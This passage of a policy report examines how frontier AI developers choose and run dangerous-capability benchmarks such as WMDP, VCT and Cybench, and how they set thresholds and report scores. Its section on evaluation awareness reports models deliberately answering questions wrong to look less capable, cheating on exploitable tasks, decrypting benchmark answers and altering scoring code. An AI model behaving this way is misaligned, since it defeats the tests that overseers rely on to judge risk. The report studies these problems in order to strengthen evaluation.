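In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed a way to make the classified tests more trustworthy without publishing them. Its paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, objects that the NSA both helps to write the benchmarks and decides which models meet them, so nobody outside can catch its errors. An error could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Developers also can't tell whether the government treats them all alike, which gives them less reason to volunteer.

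Liu's solution is to have government-funded research centres, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reprints the proposal. Under it, the same agencies would still write the benchmarks. A developer would give a research centre access to its model, and the centre would test it in a secure environment and keep full logs. For each standard, the centre would report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it doesn't, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA director would still make the final decision.

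Liu suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. Liu also proposes that NIST, the US standards agency, publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

The "undetermined" result is a good idea, because it lets a tester admit that a score falls in the uncertain range between METR's two thresholds. The centres are less independent than the proposal suggests, because although they don't take money from AI developers, they depend on the government agencies whose work they would be checking. The public would also still not know the threshold.

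By then Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories of records. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the refusal came despite a September agreement with the non-profit.

According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), one of the records is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access. The government is withholding the framework on grounds that include national security and the confidentiality of its internal deliberations. Seven pages can't hold many test questions, so the dispute over that document is probably more about rules than dangerous details.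 As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds, and the framework remained secret.

### What the law requires developers to publish

None of the three main sets of disclosure rules requires a developer to name its tests. California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a large developer to write, follow and publish a safety framework. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the framework covers the developer's capability thresholds, its measures against catastrophic risks and its internal governance. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any changes within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report on each new frontier model, including an assessment of catastrophic risks. A threshold can be a written description without a score, like OpenAI's, and the law allows redactions for reasons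 such as trade secrets and public safety.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is now very similar to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as in California, and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that smaller developers of frontier models must still publish a transparency report no later than the model's release. A delay like the one before Grok 4's model card would break that rule.

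New York could ask for more detail later. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that the act lets a new office in the state's financial regulator adopt rules to implement it. It is unclear whether the office could use that power to require named benchmarks.

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs gives its framework and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office. It publishes only summaries, and only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive material. A developer could therefore name a test to the regulator without naming it publicly.

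The AI Act also requires a public summary of a model's training data, as Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* points out. But a summary is very unlikely to show whether the data was contaminated with particular test questions.

A developer can therefore comply with all of these rules without naming a benchmark, and can remove the names it has already published. However, California's law requires a justification for any material change to a framework, along with the new text. xAI's June 2026 framework gives no reason for dropping its named tests, and California's attorney general, who enforces the law, could ask whether that change was material.

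## Choosing the tests: what WMDP, VCT, LAB-Bench, BioLP-bench and Cybench measure

For a developer choosing a benchmark to name, the obvious candidates are the five on xAI's first list, but their makers had quite different aims. WMDP's makers wanted to find out whether they could remove dangerous knowledge from a model. FutureHouse, which wants to automate scientific research, built LAB-Bench to measure its progress. A test that serves its makers' aims well can still be a poor basis for deciding to hold back a release.

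Psychologists face the same difficulty when they measure something they can't observe directly, such as personality. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what people take it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies this idea to language models. Its 29 reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

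*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, splits construct validity into several questions: whether a test covers the relevant skills, whether its scores agree with other tests of the same skill, and whether they predict what the model does outside the test. WMDP fits the survey's further point that a test can be good at detecting the effect of a change to a model even if it is a bad measure of the model's ability in general.

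### WMDP: knowledge that researchers hoped to remove

WMDP consists of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Of these, 2,225 are on cybersecurity, 1,520 on biology and 412 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *The WMDP Benchmark* that academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and that at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

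The questions are public, so they couldn't include the most dangerous knowledge. The writers asked about neighbouring topics and removed anything that reviewers flagged as sensitive. To check that the remaining questions were a reasonable proxy for the dangerous knowledge, Li and colleagues gave two models 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public ones. This is decent evidence that WMDP-Bio scores track knowledge more dangerous than the public questions cover, although it comes from only two models and both sets contain the same kind of question.

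The benchmark worked well for its original purpose. Li and colleagues' removal method cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The method also removed some harmless knowledge, since the model's score on introductory virology fell to roughly the guessing level. In a separate experiment, further training on cybersecurity text restored what the method had removed from a related model.

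Zephyr, a small model that anyone could already download, originally scored 65.5%, just above the 65% limit that xAI gave as an example.

Li and colleagues used GPT-4 rather than human experts as their upper reference point. GPT-4 scored 81.6% on biology, 51.8% on cybersecurity and 59.7% on chemistry. They accept that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. It may also have memorised the facts, especially in biology, where many questions come from open-access papers. They suggest using a high score to flag a model for fuller evaluation, such as red teaming by biosecurity experts. METR's template attaches a similarly mild action to its low-effort tests.

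The multiple-choice format also lets models get some questions right without seeing them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, gave three models only the answer options from WMDP-Bio. All three picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions. A model that got those 405 right and guessed the other 868 would score about 49%, almost twice the nominal guessing score. The models may have used some real biology to pick the likeliest option, so 49% doesn't reflect guessing alone. Still, a threshold of 50% or 60% on WMDP-Bio is much less demanding than it looks.

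The biology set in that study also has fewer questions than the 1,520 in the original paper. xAI's reference scores for GPT-4 differ slightly from the paper's, perhaps because xAI took them from a different version. A commitment that names WMDP should specify the version.

About two thirds of the questions in the cybersecurity part concern finding software weaknesses and building ways to exploit them, which is often the hardest part of an attack. Only 21 concern reconnaissance, or gathering information about a target, so a model could get them all wrong and lose less than one percentage point. In its June 2026 framework, xAI listed reconnaissance first among the areas where frontier models could already give meaningful help.

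### VCT: troubleshooting in a virology laboratory

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test because exam-style questions miss much of what makes laboratory work succeed. When an experiment fails, a researcher often has to interpret an ambiguous image and decide what to try next, using experience that isn't in any textbook. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the team recruited 68 experts, with an average of almost six years' research experience, who submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, and the team discarded any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong.

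In VCT's main scoring format, the examinee has to select every correct statement from a list and gets no credit for a partly correct selection. With five statements there are 32 possible selections, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. The virologists' average of 22.1% is therefore well above chance, though it would be below chance on a multiple-choice test with four options.

SecureBio gave each virologist questions in the specialities they had named and, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, let them use the internet. OpenAI's o3, the best model at publication, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

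Each answer records what a few experts agreed on, and one expert working alone often disagrees with that consensus, so the low score doesn't mean that working virologists are wrong about four problems in five. SecureBio thinks models reproduce the consensus well because they have learned from so much of what virologists have written. In a real laboratory a researcher would ask several colleagues, so a group of virologists might be a fairer comparison for o3 than one person. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which several models consistently disagreed with the official answer, and began to wonder how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

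VCT tests whether a model can troubleshoot standard virology techniques, which researchers use every day for beneficial work. SecureBio left out a small portion of virology that it considered too hazardous. The test therefore doesn't measure how dangerous a model's knowledge is, but SecureBio argues that a high score is still worrying because the same troubleshooting skill applies to dangerous methods.

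A sceptic could reply that only someone with training can describe a failed experiment well enough to get useful advice. SecureBio partly accepts this, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where they need an expert. SecureBio may be right, but VCT can't show whether it is, because every question starts with a clear description written by a virologist. Chan and colleagues caution that a good score doesn't establish that a model could help someone complete a whole experiment.

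Access to VCT is restricted, so an outsider who wants to repeat a developer's result needs its makers' cooperation.

### LAB-Bench and ProtocolQA: general laboratory research

*LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) is a set of 2,457 multiple-choice questions that FutureHouse developed to test models on practical research tasks, such as searching databases, reading figures and working with DNA sequences. It does not test knowledge of weapons. FutureHouse published 80% of the questions and withheld the rest to check for contamination.

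At first, models did much worse than people, though one narrowly beat them on one measure of reading tables. The comparison favoured people, who could use any tools except AI chatbots, while the models had none. Tools can make a large difference. *Biomni*, a paper on a biomedical AI agent, reports that the agent, which had specialised tools and databases, scored 74.4% on the database questions, against 74.7% for human experts and 40.8% for a simpler agent that could only write code. For the hardest questions, on multi-step DNA assembly, Rodriques warns that the human score may be too low, because many participants didn't think the questions were worth their time.

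Developers use ProtocolQA for safety testing more often than any other part of LAB-Bench. The model reads a faulty protocol and picks the right fix from a list. It needs no tools for this, so the comparison with people is fairer.

The score expected from guessing on a multiple-choice test depends on the number of options, and a model can beat it by eliminating implausible ones. Rodriques therefore recommends checking multiple-choice results against open-ended answers. Several developers now use an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, for which OpenAI uses an expert baseline of 54%, well below the 79% that experts scored on the multiple-choice version. Grok 4.6 scored 79.6% on the open-ended version, almost 26 points above the 54% baseline. Showing the wrong version's human score beside a threshold could badly mislead readers, who might think that Grok 4.6 only matched the experts.

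Rodriques believes that a scientific assistant would have to match people on every part of LAB-Bench to be valuable, and that even this wouldn't be enough. That standard is sensible for a research tool, but a would-be attacker may need help with only one of those tasks. A low overall score is therefore less reassuring than it seems, and a trigger should use the score on the relevant part alone.

### BioLP-bench: finding the mistake that matters

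BioLP-bench, a public test, also measures whether a model understands laboratory protocols, but without a list of answers to choose from. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers the safety tests of an open coding model, describes the format, which xAI's draft left open. The protocols cover 11 laboratory techniques, and each contains one deliberate error that would ruin the experiment, along with harmless changes. The model has to identify the serious error in its own words, so a guess will almost always be wrong. Another model grades the answer.

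Igor Ivanov, who created BioLP-bench, used graduate students for the human comparison because he couldn't afford more senior scientists. These students are the "average expert" in xAI's table, with a score of 38.4%. LAB-Bench's experts were PhD-level scientists, so a model that beats the human score on both tests has beaten people with different levels of training.

Ivanov has acknowledged a more serious problem, which is that the gap between two models can change sharply from one test to another. By his figures, GPT-4o scored 53% on ProtocolQA and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48%, while on BioLP-bench they scored 17% and 7.1%. A harder test should lower both scores, but it is odd that GPT-4o did only slightly better than Claude on one test and more than twice as well on the other. The format probably explains some of this, since elimination and lucky guesses raise weak models' scores on multiple-choice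 tests like ProtocolQA. Ivanov said that nobody knew the cause and that "we might not measure things we think we measure".

If a developer names only one of these tests, the result may therefore depend on which one it chose. The cautious rule is to name both and act if the model crosses either threshold.

### Cybench: hacking puzzles with a stopwatch

Cybench takes its 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden string of text. The organisers wrote the tasks for professional-level contestants. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) collected them in *Cybench* to give policymakers and developers a public measure of AI hacking ability, because outsiders couldn't run the comparable tests by OpenAI and the UK government. They checked that every task was solvable and broke the tasks into smaller steps for partial credit.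 But the usual score counts only complete solutions, and guessing a hidden string is practically impossible.

Cybench lists the time the first team took to solve each task, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, but gives no average human score. Each time comes from the fastest team in a contest among skilled people, so an ordinary security professional would presumably need longer. At publication, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 of the 40 tasks (17.5%) in a single attempt without hints. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

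These times make Cybench unusually useful for setting a threshold. A percentage threshold like xAI's 30% means 12 tasks of any difficulty. A developer could instead promise to act when its model solves any task that took the fastest team more than, say, two hours. That threshold would be easier to relate to what a human attacker can do.

A high score on Cybench doesn't show that a model can carry out a whole attack. Zhang and colleagues point out that a competition task typically involves a single skill, while a real attacker may have to chain several discoveries together. Meta tried both kinds of test on four open models. With ten attempts at each task, the models solved between 7 and 11 of Cybench's 40 tasks. They then tried to take over ten machines on a hacking-practice platform, which was a more realistic test. None of the models took over any of them, even though Meta told them what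 kinds of weakness to look for and supplied the answer whenever they failed a step. Meta had given the models only basic tools and hadn't trained away their refusals, so it may have underestimated their abilities.

All of Cybench's code and data are public. Cybench uses competitions from 2022 to 2024, which were recent when it was built, so that the solutions were less likely to be in the models' training data. This no longer protects against contamination in newer models.

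### What it means to spot an artificial error

ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench both test whether a model can find a mistake deliberately introduced into a protocol. An attacker who can look up the correct published version doesn't need this help. If the original was in the model's training data, the model may find the mistake by recognizing what changed, without understanding the biology.

BioLP-bench's harmless changes partly address this objection. A model that only compared the text with its memory would detect several differences but couldn't identify which of them would ruin the experiment. Choosing correctly requires some understanding of what each step is for, and that understanding could help someone whose experiment has failed.

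Real failures, though, often happen when the protocol is correct but the person mixed something too roughly or didn't know a trick that nobody had written down. Reading the protocol wouldn't reveal these mistakes. VCT comes closer to this situation, since its questions describe an experiment that has gone wrong and search engines don't turn up the answers.

Several newer tests try to reduce the artificiality. For OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025), scientists wrote down unpublished protocols they had used themselves and added realistic execution errors. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) uses changes that scientists made to published protocols during real experiments. *LabCompiler* (2026) separates artificial errors from mistakes that teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, made in their own protocols. If a model did well on the artificial errors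 but badly on the real ones, that would be a warning against relying on artificial errors.

A low score on ProtocolQA or BioLP-bench suggests that a model would be poor at finding out why an experiment failed. The model might still be able to explain a correct protocol, step by step, to somebody who couldn't follow it alone, because that doesn't require finding errors.

### Working from a threat scenario to a list of tests

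| Test | Questions and access | Score from guessing | Human reference | Early model score | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 4,157 with four options; public | 25%, more with shortcuts | None in the original paper | GPT-4: 81.6% biology, 51.8% cyber, 59.7% chemistry | Whether the model can put facts together into a working plan |
| VCT | 322 on virology problems, most with images; restricted | Very low | 22.1%, virologists in their own specialities | 43.8%, o3 | Whether a beginner could describe the problem and act on the advice |
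| ProtocolQA | Part of LAB-Bench's 2,457 multiple-choice questions; 80% of LAB-Bench is public | Depends on the number of options | 79%, or 54% for the open-ended version | 57.4%, GPT-4o | Whether the model can solve problems that aren't in the text |
| BioLP-bench | Open-ended, across 11 techniques; public | Close to zero | 38.4%, graduate students | 17%, GPT-4o | Whether the model can help when the protocol is correct |
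| Cybench | 40 hacking tasks; public | Practically zero | Fastest team's time, from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours | 17.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Whether the model can chain steps together against a defended network |

Starting with a threat scenario takes longer than picking from this table by reputation or copying another company's list, but it gives the developer a reason for each choice. The scenario should specify who the attacker is, what they are trying to do and what they already have. Chan and colleagues explain that what an attacker gains from AI depends on who they are. People acting alone mainly gain information and troubleshooting help, and their lack of practical skill still holds them back. An organised group can pool its members' skills and turn the same information into action. A state programme gains less relative to what it already has, but even a modest improvement could matter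 more in absolute terms.

The next step is to list the abilities that the scenario requires. For biology, Chan and colleagues recommend measuring five separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. The developer can then look for a test of each. For a lone attacker with some university biology, the five benchmarks match up like this:

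| Ability | Closest test | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | WMDP-Bio | Whether the model explains it in a form the person can use |
| Planning experiments | LAB-Bench's multi-step DNA assembly questions, for one narrow kind of planning | Most of it |
| Troubleshooting | VCT, with ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench as cheaper checks | Whether the person can describe what went wrong |
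| Physical execution | None | All of it |
| Recovery from failure | VCT, in part | Whether the model's help holds up over weeks of failed attempts |

One of Meta's hacking scenarios is an AI that takes over a well-protected corporate network without human help. WMDP-Cyber tests some of the background knowledge, and Cybench tests individual exploits. Neither tests a long chain of steps or includes defenders who notice the intrusion and respond. Meta lists both omissions among the gaps in its own testing.

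Some abilities will have two candidate tests and others none. When there are two, a test with public questions and one with private questions make a good pair. When there are none, the developer should mark the gap visibly, because readers would probably not notice a missing paragraph. Meta did this in a grid of its biology tests, using a dash to show that it had no private test of experimental design at the middle of its three levels of sensitivity.

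Finally, the developer should write down what the chosen tests don't cover, next to the threshold and before anyone knows the score. Bean and colleagues similarly ask benchmark makers to define precisely what they are measuring, list what they have left out, and report separate scores for separate skills. For the lone attacker, the note could read: "We use VCT to measure troubleshooting advice in virology. It does not measure laboratory skill, the planning of a whole project, or whether a beginner could use the advice. A low score is not evidence about any of these."

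## Setting the threshold and running the test

Once a developer has matched its tests to a threat, it has to choose a threshold score for each test and decide how the model will take the test. It should make these decisions together, because far more models will reach a 30% threshold on a hacking test if each gets ten attempts and a full set of tools than if each gets one attempt and no tools.

### How METR's template sets its thresholds

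In METR's template, a developer sets each threshold significantly below the scores of human experts and well-known models. The template also includes general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming as a second check, because a model that lags on all of these is unlikely to be far ahead in virology.

The reference scores need some care, because testers obtained them in different ways. GPT-4o's 57.4% on ProtocolQA comes from asking the model each question 32 times and counting its most common answer. Its 20% on BioLP-bench comes from a single attempt. A developer that gave its own model one attempt at ProtocolQA and compared the result with 57.4% would make the model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is. OpenAI's o1 scored 33% on BioLP-bench with its safeguards on, so it might have done better without them. (That 33% is also well above xAI's example threshold of 20%, which means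 existing models had already passed all six of the thresholds in xAI's first draft.)

Reference scores also go out of date. The template's 2024 figures include 91.0% for GPT-4o on HumanEval, a programming test. By July 2025, Qwen-3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, had scored 94.5% on HumanEval in tests for Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). If a company copied the 2024 figures today, almost any model it trained would probably exceed the threshold.

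Crossing any one threshold is enough to start the fuller evaluation, so using several tests produces some false alarms. If a harmless model had a 5% chance of crossing each of six thresholds by luck, and the results were independent, it would cross at least one about 26% of the time. That false alarm rate is acceptable when the consequence is more testing, but crossing one threshold would be a poor basis for stopping a training run.

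In the fuller evaluation, the developer reports which prerequisite tasks its model still fails after a serious effort. A committee and an outside organisation then decide which dangerous abilities the results rule out. For any ability they can't rule out, the developer adds protections or halts development and deployment until it has them. It repeats the process at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) of the last one it evaluated.

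METR also asks the developer to forecast when its models will cross the thresholds by charting how scores rise with computing power. The developer is asked to share these forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months. It can then start building safeguards months before it expects a model to cross a threshold.

The developer publishes its scores with each release. A committee approves any change to the policy at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the developer publishes the new text with a changelog and links to earlier versions. The developer must publicly justify any change to its early-warning thresholds. Under that rule, xAI could still have dropped its named tests, but it would have had to give a reason.

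### Two thresholds for one test

An example shows how METR's early-warning threshold differs from its hazardous capability indicator. Suppose a developer is worried about a model that could guide a beginner through virology work. The developer might guess that such a model would do at least as well on VCT as the average specialist, who scored 22.1%. That guess is the hazardous capability indicator. The developer then sets the early-warning threshold at, say, 15%, because it is confident that a model scoring below that doesn't have the ability.

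The seven points in between have to allow for bad luck with the questions and for better ways of prompting the model that users may find after release. They also have to allow for the next model, which may be considerably stronger, so a developer that tests twice a year needs a wider gap than one that tests every month.

The indicator is harder to set, because nobody has a model known to be dangerous to test. It is useful because the developer has to write down what it thinks a dangerous model would score. If a later model scores twice that and the developer still considers it harmless, the developer has to explain what was wrong with the original estimate.

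Shanghai AI Lab uses a similar pair of lines. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk the lab considers intolerable. Models below the yellow line are in the green zone and suitable for routine release with monitoring. Models between the lines need stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Crossing a red line means suspending development, deployment or both.

The lab applied this scheme to 18 models from Chinese, American and European developers, ranging from small open models to Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini. None crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the lab couldn't rule out that most were also in it for biological and chemical risks. For self-replication and scheming (deceiving people in pursuit of a hidden goal), most models were in the green zone, but several reasoning models, which work through a problem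 before answering, were in the yellow zone. No model crossed the yellow line for hacking or automating AI research, although these results date from July 2025 and models have since become much better at both.

A warning line that most models have already crossed can still be useful if somebody acts on it. The lab made none of the 18 models, so its yellow zone didn't require their developers to do anything. Its biology result is a good example of honest reporting, because "we can't rule it out" is often all such a test can establish. But its tests of hazardous biological and chemical knowledge also covered the model's tendency to refuse, which needs its own threshold.

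### How much of a score is luck

A model that would solve 30% of all hacking tasks like those in Cybench could score noticeably higher or lower on the benchmark's 40 tasks. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. For Cybench this gives 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/40) = 0.142, or about 14 percentage points either way.

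| Test | Threshold | Questions | 95% margin | Highest score that rules out the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 30% | 40 | 14 points | 6 correct (15%) |
| VCT | 15% | 322 | 4 points | 37 correct (11.5%) |
| WMDP-Bio | 65% | 1,273 | 2.6 points | 798 correct (62.7%) |

The thresholds are xAI's examples, and the WMDP-Bio count is for the shorter version of that test. For Grok 4, xAI left out VCT's image questions, which reduces the test to 101 questions and widens its margin to about 7 points.

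The last column shows the highest score a model can get while still leaving the developer 95% confident that its underlying success rate is below the threshold. On Cybench, that score is far below the threshold. A model that would solve 40% of such tasks in the long run has about a 7% chance of scoring below 30% by luck, which means solving 11 or fewer of the 40 tasks.

A developer can therefore write the same threshold in two ways. It can act if the score reaches 30%, or act unless the score rules out 30%. The second wording is much stricter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model when Cybench came out, solved seven tasks, so it would have stayed well under the first limit and narrowly failed the second. The second wording is better for an early warning because an imprecise test makes the developer more likely to have to act, which gives it a reason to use a longer test.

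All of this assumes that the questions are like a random sample of the problems that matter, and that success on one doesn't make success on another more likely. Cybench's tasks come from only four competitions, and tasks by the same organisers may well resemble each other, so the true margin is probably wider than 14 points. Averaging the scores from ten runs evens out the model's inconsistency but doesn't add new tasks. The margin also accounts only for luck, so even a precise score on 1,273 questions is no help if they test the wrong thing.

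### How many refusals are enough

xAI's criterion for safeguards was that its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 20, the chance of seeing 59 refusals in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 4.9%. A developer that wants 95% confidence that the rate is lower therefore needs at least 59 queries without a single failure. If the model answers one of them, the developer needs 93 queries, and if it answers two, 124.

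The minimum of 59 queries is a bad choice in practice, because good models will often fail the test. A model that answers only 2% of restricted queries comfortably meets the criterion, but it has just a 30% chance of refusing all 59. With 300 queries, the developer can allow up to eight answers at the same 95% confidence, and this model would pass about 85% of the time.

These numbers hold only if the queries are independent. Fifty-nine rewordings of one request are closer to a single query than to 59, because a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest. The result also applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Real attackers don't choose their wording at random, and they try again. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. A limit of 1 in 20 is therefore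 quite weak for a model that could do serious harm, unless the developer also detects and blocks people who keep trying.

### Testing with and without safeguards

Whoever sets a threshold has to specify whether the model takes the test with its safeguards on and, if so, how the tester counts refusals. A model with GPT-4's score of 82.2% on WMDP-Bio could get below xAI's example limit of 65% by refusing about 21% of the questions, if the tester counted refusals as wrong answers. If the tester excluded the refused questions instead, the score would still be about 82%, so the way refusals are counted can determine whether the trigger applies.

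It makes sense to test the model both with and without its safeguards, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends. The score without safeguards estimates what somebody could do with the model after getting around them, whether by prompting, further training or stealing the weights. The score with safeguards shows what an ordinary customer could get from it. Both are minimum estimates, since better prompts may bring out more ability and new attacks may defeat more of the safeguards.

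Bowen and colleagues work through the four possible combinations:

| | The model reliably refuses | The model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, stronger model |
| Dangerous ability found | May be safe to offer as a restricted online service, with strong protection against theft | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

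Either score alone would leave out something important. A model that reliably refuses could belong in either row, and publishing its weights would be reasonable only if it belonged in the first. The score without safeguards matters far more for an open model, because its refusals are easy to remove.

Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025 and found that few developers had tested their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for o1. Google reported only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards, although customers could retrain some versions without restrictions on the data. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude but didn't report how often it still refused. Meta described some hacking tests as "without guardrails", but the models in those tests still refused requests.

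The Anthropic and Meta examples suggest that a commitment should define "without safeguards" by how the model behaves. Bowen and colleagues propose that the model should comply with every request it is able to help with. This can mean extra work, because some developers train a model to refuse at the same time as they train everything else, so they have no earlier version without refusals and must build a "helpful-only" version for testing.

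If a company has real security concerns about publishing both scores, Bowen and colleagues would let it give the details to a government body and publish only whether the model crossed a threshold.

### When the tester hasn't tried hard enough

Even a model that never refuses can score badly if the tester sets it up poorly. It may have no way to run code, or it may stop after one error that a human user would fix in seconds. For tests like Cybench, where the model acts in steps, METR asks developers to try several scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and see the results), train the model to use them, and read the transcripts for simple failures. In the fuller evaluation, developers should put in as much effort as a malicious person with the model's full weights and code might. That can include training the model to attempt harmful tasks or having several copies work together.

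A model's score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. If it has a 10% chance of solving a hacking task on each independent attempt, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. Counting the best of ten attempts is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked and keep trying until it does. It is much less realistic for a question about a failed virus culture, because someone with ten different answers may not be able to tell which is right, and testing each one could take weeks. For those questions it makes more sense to score the model's most common answer, which the user could find without knowing any biology.

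Nobody can prove that a tester has found a model's best performance, but a developer can chart the score against the effort it has spent on prompts, tools and training, which METR's template also requires. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the final score is not the model's maximum. If three more weeks of work don't raise the score, the developer has a better argument that it has found the maximum, though an outsider might still find something it missed.

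### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and they usually look for it in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In one OpenAI training run, signs of awareness rose from 2% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no signs of awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

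The worst case for a capability threshold is a model that fails on purpose. Quartz describes one that reasoned through its options and then answered six out of ten questions wrong to appear less capable. A developer that looked only at the score would have concluded that the model didn't know the answers.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave better than usual. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task that was easy to cheat on. With ordinary instructions, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began by saying that the task was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on the experiment and calls the results tentative. Still, Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming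 task with exploitable flaws, so its very low cheating rate on most of the purpose-built tests probably overstates its honesty.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared models' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use, looking at long tasks in which a model acting as an agent runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

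They then changed what the models were told. Telling the models only that the task was a test made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming an incorrect one lowered it. *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, an article by the consultancy SEIKOURI, reports a 74-point swing for GPT-6.1 Sol in one OpenAI experiment.

These results may be more consistent than they seem. The sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is a fair hint about the objective. If the objective is what matters, a developer can't just remove the word "test" from its instructions, but also has to check what the model believes the task is for. However, Hsu and Arnesen studied safe conduct, and their findings may not carry over to a virology quiz, where the objective is obvious and the main worry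 is that the model will fail deliberately.

A model that recognises a test can even get a higher capability score. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. NIST lists similar problems that other testers found, including models that looked up answers online and others that altered the code that scored them. A developer can prevent much of this by cutting off internet access and keeping the scoring code where the model can't reach it.

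Deliberate failure is harder to prevent. One check is to train a copy of the model on similar questions. If a small amount of training raises the score sharply, the model probably had the ability all along, and either the prompts were poor or it was holding back. Another check is to compare its score with those of models of similar general ability. If it matches them at chemistry and programming but falls far behind on virology, the gap needs an explanation. The Decoder reports a proposal to make evaluation awareness a separate metric, which would at least show readers how often the model appeared to notice it was being tested.

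More realistic tests help too. OpenAI has tried starting its tests with the opening parts of real conversations, which seems to make models significantly less aware that they are being tested. The method works best for problems that are fairly common in real use, so it is unlikely to show whether a model can help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with auditors who look for bad behaviour.

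### A model clause

The clause below is for a developer whose models are well behind the leaders. The figures are illustrative, but they follow from the calculations above. A score at or below the limit of 37 correct answers rules out a success rate of 15% or more on VCT with 95% confidence, and 72 is the lowest score above the specialists' average. A leading model would exceed both limits, and its developer would have to add safeguards and start the fuller evaluation at once.

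> **Virology troubleshooting**
>
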